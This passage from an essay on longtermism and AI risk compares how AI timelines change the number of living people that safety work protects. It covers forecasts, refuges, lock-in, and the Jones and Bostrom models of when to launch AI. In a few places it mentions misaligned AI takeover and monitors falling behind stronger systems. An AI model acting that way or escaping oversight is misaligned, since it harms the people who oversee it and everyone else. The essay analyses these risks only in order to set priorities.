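The costs per life in the last section hold only if nearly everyone alive today is still alive when an AI catastrophe strikes. That would be roughly true in 2030, but by 2105 most people alive today will have died. The result of the near-term test therefore depends partly on timelines, which are beliefs about when AI capable of transforming or endangering the world will arrive.

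### The argument from dates

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander started his argument that AI safety doesn't need longtermism from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Someone who was fifty when he wrote in 2022 would turn eighty in 2052, so most of his readers could expect to be alive then. He thought the same reasoning covered pandemics and nuclear war, because the average project that longtermists funded aimed to prevent one within 10 to 30 years. He added that longtermists who call this "the most important century" expect most existential risk to come before 2100.

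The last point supports his argument less than the others do, because "before 2100" includes many years in which most people alive today will already have died of other causes. Cotra's forecast also gave a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2052 or never.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument later in 2022, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. By then Cotra had revised her forecast and thought transformative AI was more likely than not by 2040, and Yglesias joked that AI might take over before your new roof needs replacing. He argued that the controversial question is the empirical one of whether AI is likely to kill everyone within a few decades, and that hardly anyone needs a philosophical argument to want to prevent that.

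His example was a team working on mosquito nets that discovers a new malaria parasite, one very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people alive today. The team would need to convince everyone that the parasite was real, and the worldview that had led them to study malaria would be irrelevant. One reader replied that Yglesias might as well write about how soon Zorp the Surveyor, a god from a television comedy, was coming to destroy the world. That reader didn't believe in the danger, so caring more about future generations would not have changed their mind.

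The parasite example is a good argument about whom the danger affects, but it doesn't show whether fighting the parasite is the best use of the next dollar. That depends on how many living people the dollar would save.

### How many of today's people would still be alive

We can estimate how many people alive today will still be alive in a future year by taking the UN's projected population for that year and subtracting everyone born in the meantime. The UN's tables come in five-year steps, so it is easiest to count from 2025, when the world had 8.23 billion people according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

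The Population Institute (2025) puts the world's population in 2030 at about 8.5 billion. Around 645 million of them will be under five, according to UN figures collected in *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024). That leaves about 7.9 billion people who were already alive in 2025.

Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* puts the world population in 2055 at 9.85 billion. Liu's figures imply that roughly 3.9 billion of those people will be under thirty, which leaves 5.95 billion aged thirty or older.

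Anyone alive in 2025 who is still living in 2105 will be at least eighty. *World Getting Old*, from LTC News, reports an older UN projection of 944 million people that age in 2100, and the number for 2105 is probably similar. Nearly all of them are children or teenagers now. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives about 2.67 billion people under twenty in 2026, so about a third of them would have to reach their eighties or nineties for the projection to be right.

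The survivors will also be older, so each would have less life left to lose. A catastrophe takes away one year of life for every person who would otherwise have been alive in each later year, so we can calculate the total loss by adding up the survivors year by year. The same subtraction gives 6.41 billion survivors in 2050. In 2090 the survivors will be the people aged 65 or over. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects 2.2 billion people in that age group by the late 2070s, and the Pew Research Center gives about 2.4 billion for 2100, so 2.3 billion is a fair guess for 2090. For the table, we draw straight lines between these points and assume that the survivors of 2105 would live eight more years on average. The last two columns apply the results to the $1 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

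| Year of the catastrophe | People alive in 2025 who are still alive | Average years left | Lives the programme saves | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 7.9 billion (96%) | 44 | 79,000 | $12,700 | $290 |
| 2055 | 5.95 billion (72%) | 30 | 59,500 | $16,800 | $570 |
| 2105 | 0.94 billion (11%) | 8 | 9,400 | $106,000 | $13,300 |

Preventing a catastrophe in 2030 rather than 2055 would save only a third more of the people alive today and twice as many years of their lives. The results change much more between the middle of the century and the end. Saving a life costs about eight times as much if the catastrophe is 80 years away rather than 5, and saving a year of life costs more than forty times as much.

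For a government, discounting widens the gap further. Suppose it counts everyone in the world who was alive in 2025, values each life at $7 million and discounts at 7% a year. The programme is then worth about $390 billion if the catastrophe would come in 2030, $55 billion if in 2055, and $290 million if in 2105, which is less than the programme costs. A programme that would easily pass a cost-benefit test can therefore fail it purely because the danger is further away. At a discount rate of 3%, the programme would pass even if the catastrophe would come in 2105.

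The table leaves out children born after 2025, though near-term concerns usually include people who will be alive within the next few decades. If we count everyone alive in 2055, the programme saves 98,500 people from a catastrophe in that year, at about $10,200 each. By this measure, it does slightly more good if the danger is thirty years away than if it is five years away, because the population is growing. Timelines matter most if we count only people alive now.

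Nobody knows the date, so we should average over the possibilities. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance the catastrophe would come in 2030 and a 90% chance it would come in 2105, the programme saves about 16,400 of today's people in expectation. Nearly half of these come from the 10% chance of 2030. So even if someone expects AI to take a long time, much of their near-term reason for acting can come from the chance that it arrives early.

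### What the date leaves out

People often talk as if short timelines alone made AI work urgent, but the number of living people saved depends on three separate beliefs:

lives saved = people still alive × chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the money removes.

If a catastrophe in 2030 has a 10% chance of happening, and $1 billion removes one part in 10,000 of that chance, the money saves an expected 7.9 billion × 10% × 1/10,000 = 79,000 lives, as in the table. Someone who agrees about the date but puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would get 7,900, as would someone who accepts the 10% but thinks the money would achieve a tenth as much. Disagreements of this size are common, and they affect the estimate far more than whether the date is 2030 or 2055.

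The three beliefs also affect each other. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought expects the risk of AI taking over to be higher on short timelines, mainly because AI would probably improve faster once it had automated the research. People would have less time to react, and the weaker systems they use to monitor stronger ones would quickly fall behind. On the other hand, AI built by current methods may be safer than whatever replaces it, because today's systems learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values.

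The effect of short timelines on what money can achieve is harder to judge. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean how much good a person or a sum of money could be expected to do if a given scenario came true, however likely that is. People often claim that the shortest timelines have the most leverage, because fewer people would be working on the problem and the risk would be higher. Forethought replies that longer timelines leave more time for money, staff and knowledge to grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have had time to notice the problem, so less risk would probably be left for anyone else to remove.

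Forethought concludes that the answer differs for researchers and donors. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage on short timelines. Funders may have more leverage if AI arrives closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start organizations or train people. A slower transition might also let funders pay for huge numbers of AI workers to do safety research while people can still control those workers. Some projects, such as getting high school students interested in the field, take too long to help if AI arrives in 2027.

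Lifland's estimate of $375 per life assumed spending of $100 million a year for thirty years. If the catastrophe came in 2030, funders spending at that rate could use only about a sixth of the money beforehand, and some of the research it paid for would finish too late. A larger annual budget might make up for the lost time, but only if there were enough good projects to fund.

A catastrophe in 2030 would kill a third more of today's people than one in 2055, so preventing the earlier one would save more of them. The shorter deadline would cancel this advantage if it made each dollar 25% less effective. If we count years of life instead of lives, the loss would have to be 50%. Losses of this size seem quite possible for a large grant but less likely for a researcher who already knows what to do next week.

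Yglesias raised a different doubt about the third belief. Replying to Lifland's argument that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people, he wrote that he thought the whole idea of prioritizing was "a little bit fake". As a columnist, he could help by writing about AI risk occasionally, but he thought writing about it every week would only bore people. He was already doing almost everything he could about AI while giving 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund for global health. He had never seen anyone say they needed another $75 million to carry out a plan with a high probability of preventing extinction, and he was fairly sure anyone with such a plan would get the money.

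That describes his own position well, because his columns and his donations didn't compete. But a foundation deciding between a safety laboratory and malaria medicine faces a trade-off, and short AI timelines don't settle which it should fund. Few AI safety grants have a high probability of preventing extinction, so funders usually have to decide how much a small chance of preventing it is worth.

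### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Forecasts have changed a great deal since Cotra's, and not always in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report based on The Guardian's coverage, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many other people had also pushed their dates back during the previous year, as they realized how uneven AI's abilities were.

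The group then moved its dates earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that progress in coding had been faster than the group expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system counts as an automated coder if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

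The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change was an estimate by the AI evaluation organization METR that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration from AI by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

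Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but says a more precise one would have been better. Using a definition of powerful AI written to make the prediction testable, it estimates about a 6% chance that the prediction will come true.

These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and a catastrophe might come years later or not at all. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s, several years after it automates research. According to Antena 3, the December forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity. Lifland and colleagues think the danger is great because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but someone could accept all their dates and reject that judgement.

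Shorter timelines have surprisingly little effect on the number of living people at stake. If the catastrophe came in 2028 instead of 2034, about 6% more of today's people would be alive to die in it, and they would lose about 15% more years of life. The 2026 forecasts could still greatly change what a donor should do, mainly by changing how dangerous the donor thinks AI will be and how quickly they think money can help.

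### The timing of the risk and the timing of the loss

Alexander and Yglesias are right that short timelines give people alive today a strong reason to care, but the reason that concerns future generations still applies. Suppose a fire tonight would destroy the only copy of a book that people would otherwise read for the next three hundred years. The danger is immediate, but most of the loss falls on readers who haven't been born. The same is true of extinction in 2030, which would kill about 8.5 billion people and prevent all later generations from existing.

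Timelines affect the two tests so differently because the near-term test compares the short-term benefits (S) with a bar, and the rival test compares them with the long-term benefits (L). The next table uses the more effective version of the $1 billion programme, which lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, and the cautious estimate of 10¹³ future lives. The charity could save 200,000 people with the same money.

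| Year of the catastrophe | Today's people saved (S) | Beats the charity on S alone? | Future lives saved (L) | L ÷ S |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 790,000 | yes | 1 billion | about 1,270 |
| 2055 | 595,000 | yes | 1 billion | about 1,680 |
| 2105 | 94,000 | no | 1 billion | about 10,600 |

For a donor who counts only people alive today and compares the work with the charity, the work is longtermist if the catastrophe would come in 2105 but not if it would come in 2030 or 2055, even though the research, its cost and its effect on the risk are the same in every row. By the rival test, more than 99.9% of the value lies in the long term whichever date is right.

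L barely changes because the wait is short compared with the future. At current birth rates, about 10 billion people will be born in the next eighty years, which is 0.1% of 10¹³. Other disasters might end humanity before AI does, which would reduce L somewhat more. On Thorstad's pessimistic assumption of a 20% risk of extinction every century, humanity has an 84% chance of lasting eighty years. That would reduce L by about a sixth, whereas deaths from other causes among people alive today reduce S by nearly nine-tenths.

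The date could also affect how good the future is if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Two people at Forethought separately estimated this on a scale where 1 is a near-best future. They multiplied the chances that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values get power, and that those people avoid serious mistakes when they reflect on their values or try to cooperate. One estimated the value at 0.21 if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, 0.27 if by 2035, and 0.14 if by 2045. The other estimated 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both estimates are highest for 2035. A sudden transition in 2027 makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and a later one makes it more likely that authoritarian countries, especially China, will control more of the future.

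The two estimators disagree about the absolute values by a factor of three to five, and they admit that they could easily have put 2027 first on another day. But both estimate that L changes by less than a factor of two between the dates. The number of today's people still alive falls by only about a sixth between 2027 and 2045, so the date may affect L more than S. That would matter to a longtermist deciding which scenario to prepare for, but even if L were halved, it would still be hundreds of times larger than S.

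The argument from short timelines shows that someone can want work on AI risk done without being a longtermist. Its supporters sometimes conclude more than this, but it doesn't show that the work has little long-term value, or that a longtermist who does it is really acting for people alive today.

### If timelines lengthen again

The December 2025 revision shows that forecasts can move later as well as earlier. Another delay of three to five years would by itself make little difference to S. The more effective programme would still save more of today's people than the charity as long as at least 2 billion of them were alive when the catastrophe struck, which projections suggest will be true until about 2093. But if we compare years of life instead of lives, the charity, at roughly $70 per year of life, overtakes the programme if the catastrophe would come after about 2061. This is because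 the charity saves young children, while the programme would by then be saving people who are mostly past middle age.

A delay would change more than the number of survivors. Forethought expects longer timelines to bring a lower risk of takeover and more spending on safety by governments and other institutions. Both would probably reduce what an extra dollar could achieve, so the work could fall below the charity's bar well before 2093. Forethought still sees a case for funding some work now, because something would be lost by waiting, even if the danger is decades away and people living closer to it could do the work with better knowledge. Building a strong AI safety field in China, for example, would take many years and would matter most if AI arrived late.

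A longtermist could respond to the delay by switching to whatever now does the most for the future, but MacAskill feared that people who had joined for their own safety would not. He compared this with persuading people to eat less meat for their health. They might eat less beef but more chicken, which doesn't help an advocate whose concern is animals.

An unconvinced commenter replied to MacAskill that nobody will work on AI risk without accepting the arguments that AI is dangerous, and that longtermism makes little difference to people who already accept them. That seems right as long as the danger those arguments describe would come within most people's lifetimes. Someone who expected it in 2105 could still think it very likely, but their work would protect only about one in nine of the people alive today, so they would have less reason to do it unless they also cared about people not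 yet born.

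## AI work that near-term concerns would not support

The $1 billion programme in the earlier examples would protect nearly everyone alive today, so whether near-term concerns support it depends on what it costs, how well it works and when the danger comes. Other work on AI risk would protect very few living people even if it fully succeeded, and some of it could shorten their lives.

### Refuges

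Shulman and Thornley call something a pure longtermist good if it does little for the present generation but improves humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge. In the most expensive version they describe, residents live permanently cut off from everyone else in self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground.

A refuge would save far fewer people alive today than alignment research would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1.65 billion, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone outside it, and that the survivors would then have a 1-in-100 chance of rebuilding civilization. In expectation, the refuge saves one person alive today, at over 200 times what an American agency would pay to prevent a death and about 400,000 times what it costs to save a life with malaria medicine. The refuge also lowers the risk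 of extinction by 1 in 100,000, as the AI programme does, so the two do equally well for future generations. But the AI programme also saves 80,000 living people.

Refuges would probably protect people less well from AI than from other dangers, because a superintelligence trying to kill people could search for survivors. They make more sense for a disaster that AI only helps to cause, such as a pandemic started by terrorists who used AI to design the pathogen.

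Shulman and Thornley propose that governments count as a benefit whatever citizens would willingly pay for the sake of their moral commitments, rather than build refuges against citizens' wishes. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when something they care about morally is neglected. American agencies have occasionally reasoned this way. When the Justice Department wrote rules on access for disabled people, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each. If 330 million Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

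Economists' standard objection to counting what people would pay to benefit others is that someone who cares about other people also cares about the costs they bear, so if we count both the benefits and the costs, they cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that the objection doesn't apply to refuges, because future generations receive the benefit without paying for it.

The $5 a year is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley point to further results from the British survey that Schubert, Caviola and Faber published in 2019, which was based on Parfit's thought experiment. The share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers suggest that persuasion could work, but nobody in the survey had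 to pay anything. In a discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, a reader argued from people's saving habits, falling birth rates and politics that they care little about the distant future. That is a good reason to doubt that most people would make large sacrifices, though they would need only a weak concern for the future to pay $5 a year.

It seems wrong to count the $5 as a near-term benefit, because the citizens would be paying for the sake of people who don't exist yet. If it did count, refuges could pass a cost-benefit test and would not be longtermist by the government's standard. By the same reasoning, any longtermist's hopes for the year 30,000 would be a near-term reason to act on them. The near-term test is useful only if near-term concerns exclude what living people want for the distant future.

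### Catastrophes that leave people alive

People don't need to be longtermists to oppose extinction, but other existential catastrophes may seem different. Humanity might permanently adopt bad values or lose advanced technology, or it might stop developing far short of what it could have achieved. Each of these is an *existential* catastrophe because humanity loses its long-term potential, and we can't describe that loss without referring to a better future that people might have had. On this argument, only longtermists have reason to work on existential risk as a whole, even if everyone has reason to prevent extinction.

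The argument is right about the definition, but there can be other reasons to prevent the same events. A worldwide dictatorship would harm the people living under it whether or not it lasted forever. Suppose it made every remaining year of their lives a quarter worse. For eight billion people with an average of 40 years left, the loss would equal 80 billion years of healthy life, or two billion early deaths. A $1 billion programme that lowered the chance of such a dictatorship by 1 in 100,000 would do as much good for people alive today as saving 20,000 lives at $50,000 each. A government that counted everyone in the world would pay that, but a donor would prefer a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

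In Greaves and MacAskill's example, a dictator eventually hands power to an AI successor with the same ideology. The dictatorship matters to longtermists because it is permanent, but its permanence would make little difference to people alive today, for whom a regime that lasts 60 years is nearly as bad as one that lasts a million. Near-term concerns strongly support work to keep the dictator from taking power. But if the handover would come in 2100, work aimed only at preventing it would do little for people alive today, most of whom would be dead by then.

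Near-term concerns give even less reason to prevent a lock-in that is comfortable for the people who live through it. Suppose governments agree in the 2030s that whoever first reaches another star system owns it forever. Nobody alive today is likely to lose much, and some might benefit. But the rule could determine who controls most of humanity's resources for millions of years.

Someone who cares about their great-grandchildren, but not about people in the year one million, has some reason to prevent bad rules that would start to hurt people in a century. This reason goes beyond near-term concerns in the usual sense, but it doesn't depend on the enormous populations in longtermist calculations.

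### Making a surviving future better

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. He distinguishes two ways to improve the future. "Surviving" means avoiding a near-term catastrophe that leaves the future with roughly no value, and "Flourishing" means improving the future we get if we avoid one. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that failing to survive covers extinction and anything else that soon locks in a future of almost no value. MacAskill includes a takeover by misaligned AI.

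To compare the two, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future, if we survive, will be 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 90% to its value, with an 80% chance that we survive to enjoy it, a gain of 72%. The second gain is larger by a factor of

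(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 36.

If the chance of survival is 95% and the surviving future would be only 5% as good as it could be, making that future as good as possible would add 361 times as much expected value as removing every risk to survival. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would be as good as removing every risk to survival.

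MacAskill thinks this work is neglected, and his explanation resembles the near-term test. People want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, so survival already gets attention for both selfish and moral reasons. They have much less reason to care whether a future that would seem wonderful to us is still far worse than it could have been. A longtermist who wants to do what nobody else will should therefore consider work other than preventing extinction. He also accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

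The areas he suggests differ in how much they would help people alive today. Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI would help them greatly. Giving advanced AI good, reflective values, rather than only making it accept correction, might also help them if those systems soon run much of the economy. Rules for settling space would hardly affect them, and most work on the rights of digital beings would also have little effect on them if such beings become common only much later.

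It is unclear whether anyone can improve the distant future in these ways, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that this work is comparable in priority to work on survival. The factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, but a donor has to compare what the next grant would do. On his numbers, the $1 billion AI programme is worth a millionth of the best possible future, because it raises the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 and the surviving future is only 10% as good as it could be. Another grant could match it by raising the value of that future from 10% to 10.000125%. Nobody knows how to tell whether a treaty on space would produce even this small an increase or do the same amount of harm.

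People also disagree about what a good future is, so a longtermist who tried to settle the future's values now might cause the kind of lock-in that others fear. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which society can steer itself towards very good outcomes without having chosen one in advance. He thinks it would probably involve very low existential risk, the survival of many moral views and careful collective decisions.

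### Delaying advanced AI

Refuges and rules for space cost mostly money, whereas delaying advanced AI could lead to more deaths, because an AI that worked as intended might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population.

Suppose successful AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 62 million more deaths, so it would help people alive today only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, a cut of about 0.4 points would be enough.

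A longtermist would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in extinction risk. If 10¹³ future lives are at stake, 62 million deaths are equivalent to a 1-in-160,000 risk of extinction, or about 0.0006 percentage points. Larger estimates of the number of future lives lower this threshold further. Any delay that reduces extinction risk by between 0.0006 and 0.75 percentage points is therefore good by the longtermist's calculation but bad for people alive today.

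Suppose the risk of launching AI now is 20%, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points, which makes the delay well worth it for people alive today. After about nine years the risk is down to 7.5%, and another year would remove only 0.75 points, so near-term concerns support launching. A longtermist would wait about 77 years, until the risk was roughly 1 in 16,000. By then, nearly nine in ten of the people alive at the start would have died. Safety research is unlikely to progress so steadily for so long, but in this example the first nine years of delay would count as ordinary prudence under the near-term test, and the next 68 as longtermist.

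Not every longtermist has to accept the 77 years. Someone who considers the far future *a* key moral priority can refuse to let 62 million people die for a 1-in-160,000 improvement in humanity's chances. Such a small improvement would also be almost impossible to verify. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make matters worse. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military, or computing power might build up during the pause and make AI advance more suddenly afterwards. A pause expected to lower the risk by 1 in 160,000 could easily raise it by more.

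### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The calculation above includes only deaths, but AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for that wealth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from one more year of AI is therefore 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so the extra year is worth having.

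As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI once it is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility, people should use the AI for 40 years. Their consumption rises 55-fold, and they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists think is realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the first year's 12% loss would exceed its 10% gain.

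In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at launch and can cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking when AI raises growth from 2% to 10%.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI brings growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
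| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because, in the model, extra years keep their value, while extra consumption is worth less the more people already have. Someone who is already comfortable gains much more from another century of life than from a tenth car. Even infinite consumption raises the 4.9% only to 7.1%.

The model counts later generations, so it isn't purely near-term, but it discounts the future, giving roughly half the weight to the first 35 years. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because many more generations benefit from the longer lives and the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of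 births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve it.

This is compatible with longtermists being more cautious, because Jones compares launching now with never launching. Suppose humanity could last another million years, and a successful launch would double the population throughout that time. Waiting a year would lose about one part in two million of that future's value. A longtermist could accept a 50% risk if it were the only way to ever double human lifespans, and still want to wait a year if that reduced the risk by 1 in 2 million.

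Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends Jones's paper in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which adds the option of a pause. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing is best under some assumptions where the original results had not shown this.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

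Bostrom's paper is mainly about waiting to launch AI, and it counts only people who already exist. In his simplest model, where the only alternative is never to launch, the highest acceptable risk is 97%. That limit falls to about 44% if people discount later years of life by 3% a year.

When waiting is possible, the best delay before launch depends on the risk and the speed of safety research. In Bostrom's model, with an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is eight months if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 2.6 years if it removes half. If research removes none, the model's best option is to launch at once, even at a risk of 95%.

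Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting. He converts the average of 40 years that people have left into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the 0.75% implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive now are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than he assumes. The next table repeats his calculation with death rates of 0.75% now, 0.9% in ten years and about 1% in seventeen, which roughly match the population projections used earlier for people already alive. In this calculation, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

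| Risk if AI launches now | Best delay in Bostrom's model | Best delay with realistic death rates |
|---:|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | about 10 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | about 17 years |

The correction doesn't affect the 97%, which depends only on the average number of years left. But it means that people who care only about those alive today could have good reason to support a much longer delay than Bostrom's figures suggest, if they think the risk is high.

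The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, people should reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Near-term concerns might therefore support a pause before full deployment while opposing a slowdown today.

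On Bostrom's analysis, people who are elderly, seriously ill or poor should generally want AI sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, because the elderly and the ill have little time to wait and the poor have less to lose.

### Objections to letting the living decide

The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that the paper ignores future generations, whose importance Bostrom did so much to establish. Bostrom had said that he was leaving them for later work. In the comments on the paper, he added that he wouldn't endorse its standpoint as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but Häggström worries that politicians and AI companies will use the result without the qualification.

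He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people alive today want. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. People may not want to maximize their expected years of life. They may value the years they already expect more than an extra thousand, or want their children to grow up in a world they recognize. If we respect those wishes, near-term concerns could support a longer delay than either Bostrom or Jones calculates. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

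One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. This overstates what the model implies. If success means 1,400 years of life and failure means losing 40, the gamble is justified only if the chance of success is at least about 3%, and medieval alchemists had no such chance. But a longer potential life would lower that threshold, and the commenter is right that every generation would have some reason to gamble with the existence of all later ones.

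Jones notes another limitation of his model, which applies to any calculation based on each person's chance of dying. It treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. These are the same for a living person who cares only about their own survival, but very different for a longtermist, because in the first case 90% of humanity survives and can continue.

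In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier launches than would be best for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. With better techniques, a selfish developer might launch a system it would otherwise have held back, while a longtermist would use the same techniques and keep waiting.

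### The verdicts for each kind of work

The table shows how near-term and long-term concerns apply to each kind of work. The government counts everyone in the world, and the charity saves a life for about $5,000.

| Kind of work | Near-term verdict | Long-term verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research to prevent extinction within a few decades | Passes the government's bar easily; passes the charity's only if it removes enough risk for its cost | Worth doing, with most of its value in the long term |
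| Refuges | Fails both bars | Worth doing if survivors could rebuild |
| Preventing a harsh worldwide dictatorship in the next few decades | Can pass the government's bar easily; needs to be very effective to pass the charity's | Worth doing, especially if the dictatorship would last |
| Preventing a dictatorship's handover to an AI successor in 2100 | Little support | Worth doing if the successor would otherwise rule for very long |
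| Rules for settling space | Little support | Possibly very valuable, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| A year's delay that removes more than 0.75 points of extinction risk | Worth doing if AI would prevent all other deaths | Worth doing |
| A year's delay that removes between 0.0006 and 0.75 points | Harmful if AI would prevent all other deaths | Worth doing for a strong longtermist who trusts the estimate |

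## Classifying by motive or cause area, and what depends on the label

People who call AI safety longtermist often mean either that the people doing it want to improve the distant future or only that it is the sort of thing longtermists do. Neither meaning is a claim about the work's effects. Lizka Vaintrob separated the two in an August 2023 forum post, *"Longtermist causes" is a tricky classification*.

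### Motives and cause areas

A project is longtermist by motive if its main purpose is to influence the long-term future. It is longtermist by cause area if it belongs to a cluster of causes that longtermists have tended to favour, including AI safety, biosecurity and preventing global conflict. Work on better flu vaccines is longtermist by cause area because of its link with biosecurity, even if the developers only want fewer people to catch flu. Someone may also worry about future economic stagnation for longtermist reasons, though few people would list it as a longtermist cause. Vaintrob counted AI alignment work aimed at reducing existential risk as longtermist in both senses.

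A researcher may work on a longtermist cause without having a longtermist motive. Vaintrob imagines Gascon, who works on AI safety because he finds his project interesting or thinks AI is a near-term harm, and Baymax, who works on using far-UVC light against pathogens because a pandemic could come soon. Somebody who assumes that both are longtermists might put Gascon in charge of grants meant to improve the long-term future, or waste time trying to argue Baymax out of a philosophy that Baymax doesn't hold. People can also wrongly infer a cause from a motive. In another example, Pluto accepts the case for longtermism, so people suggest jobs in AI safety and never mention animal welfare. One reader who works on pandemic preparedness had assumed that the field was longtermist and felt uncomfortable about having no settled view of the philosophy.

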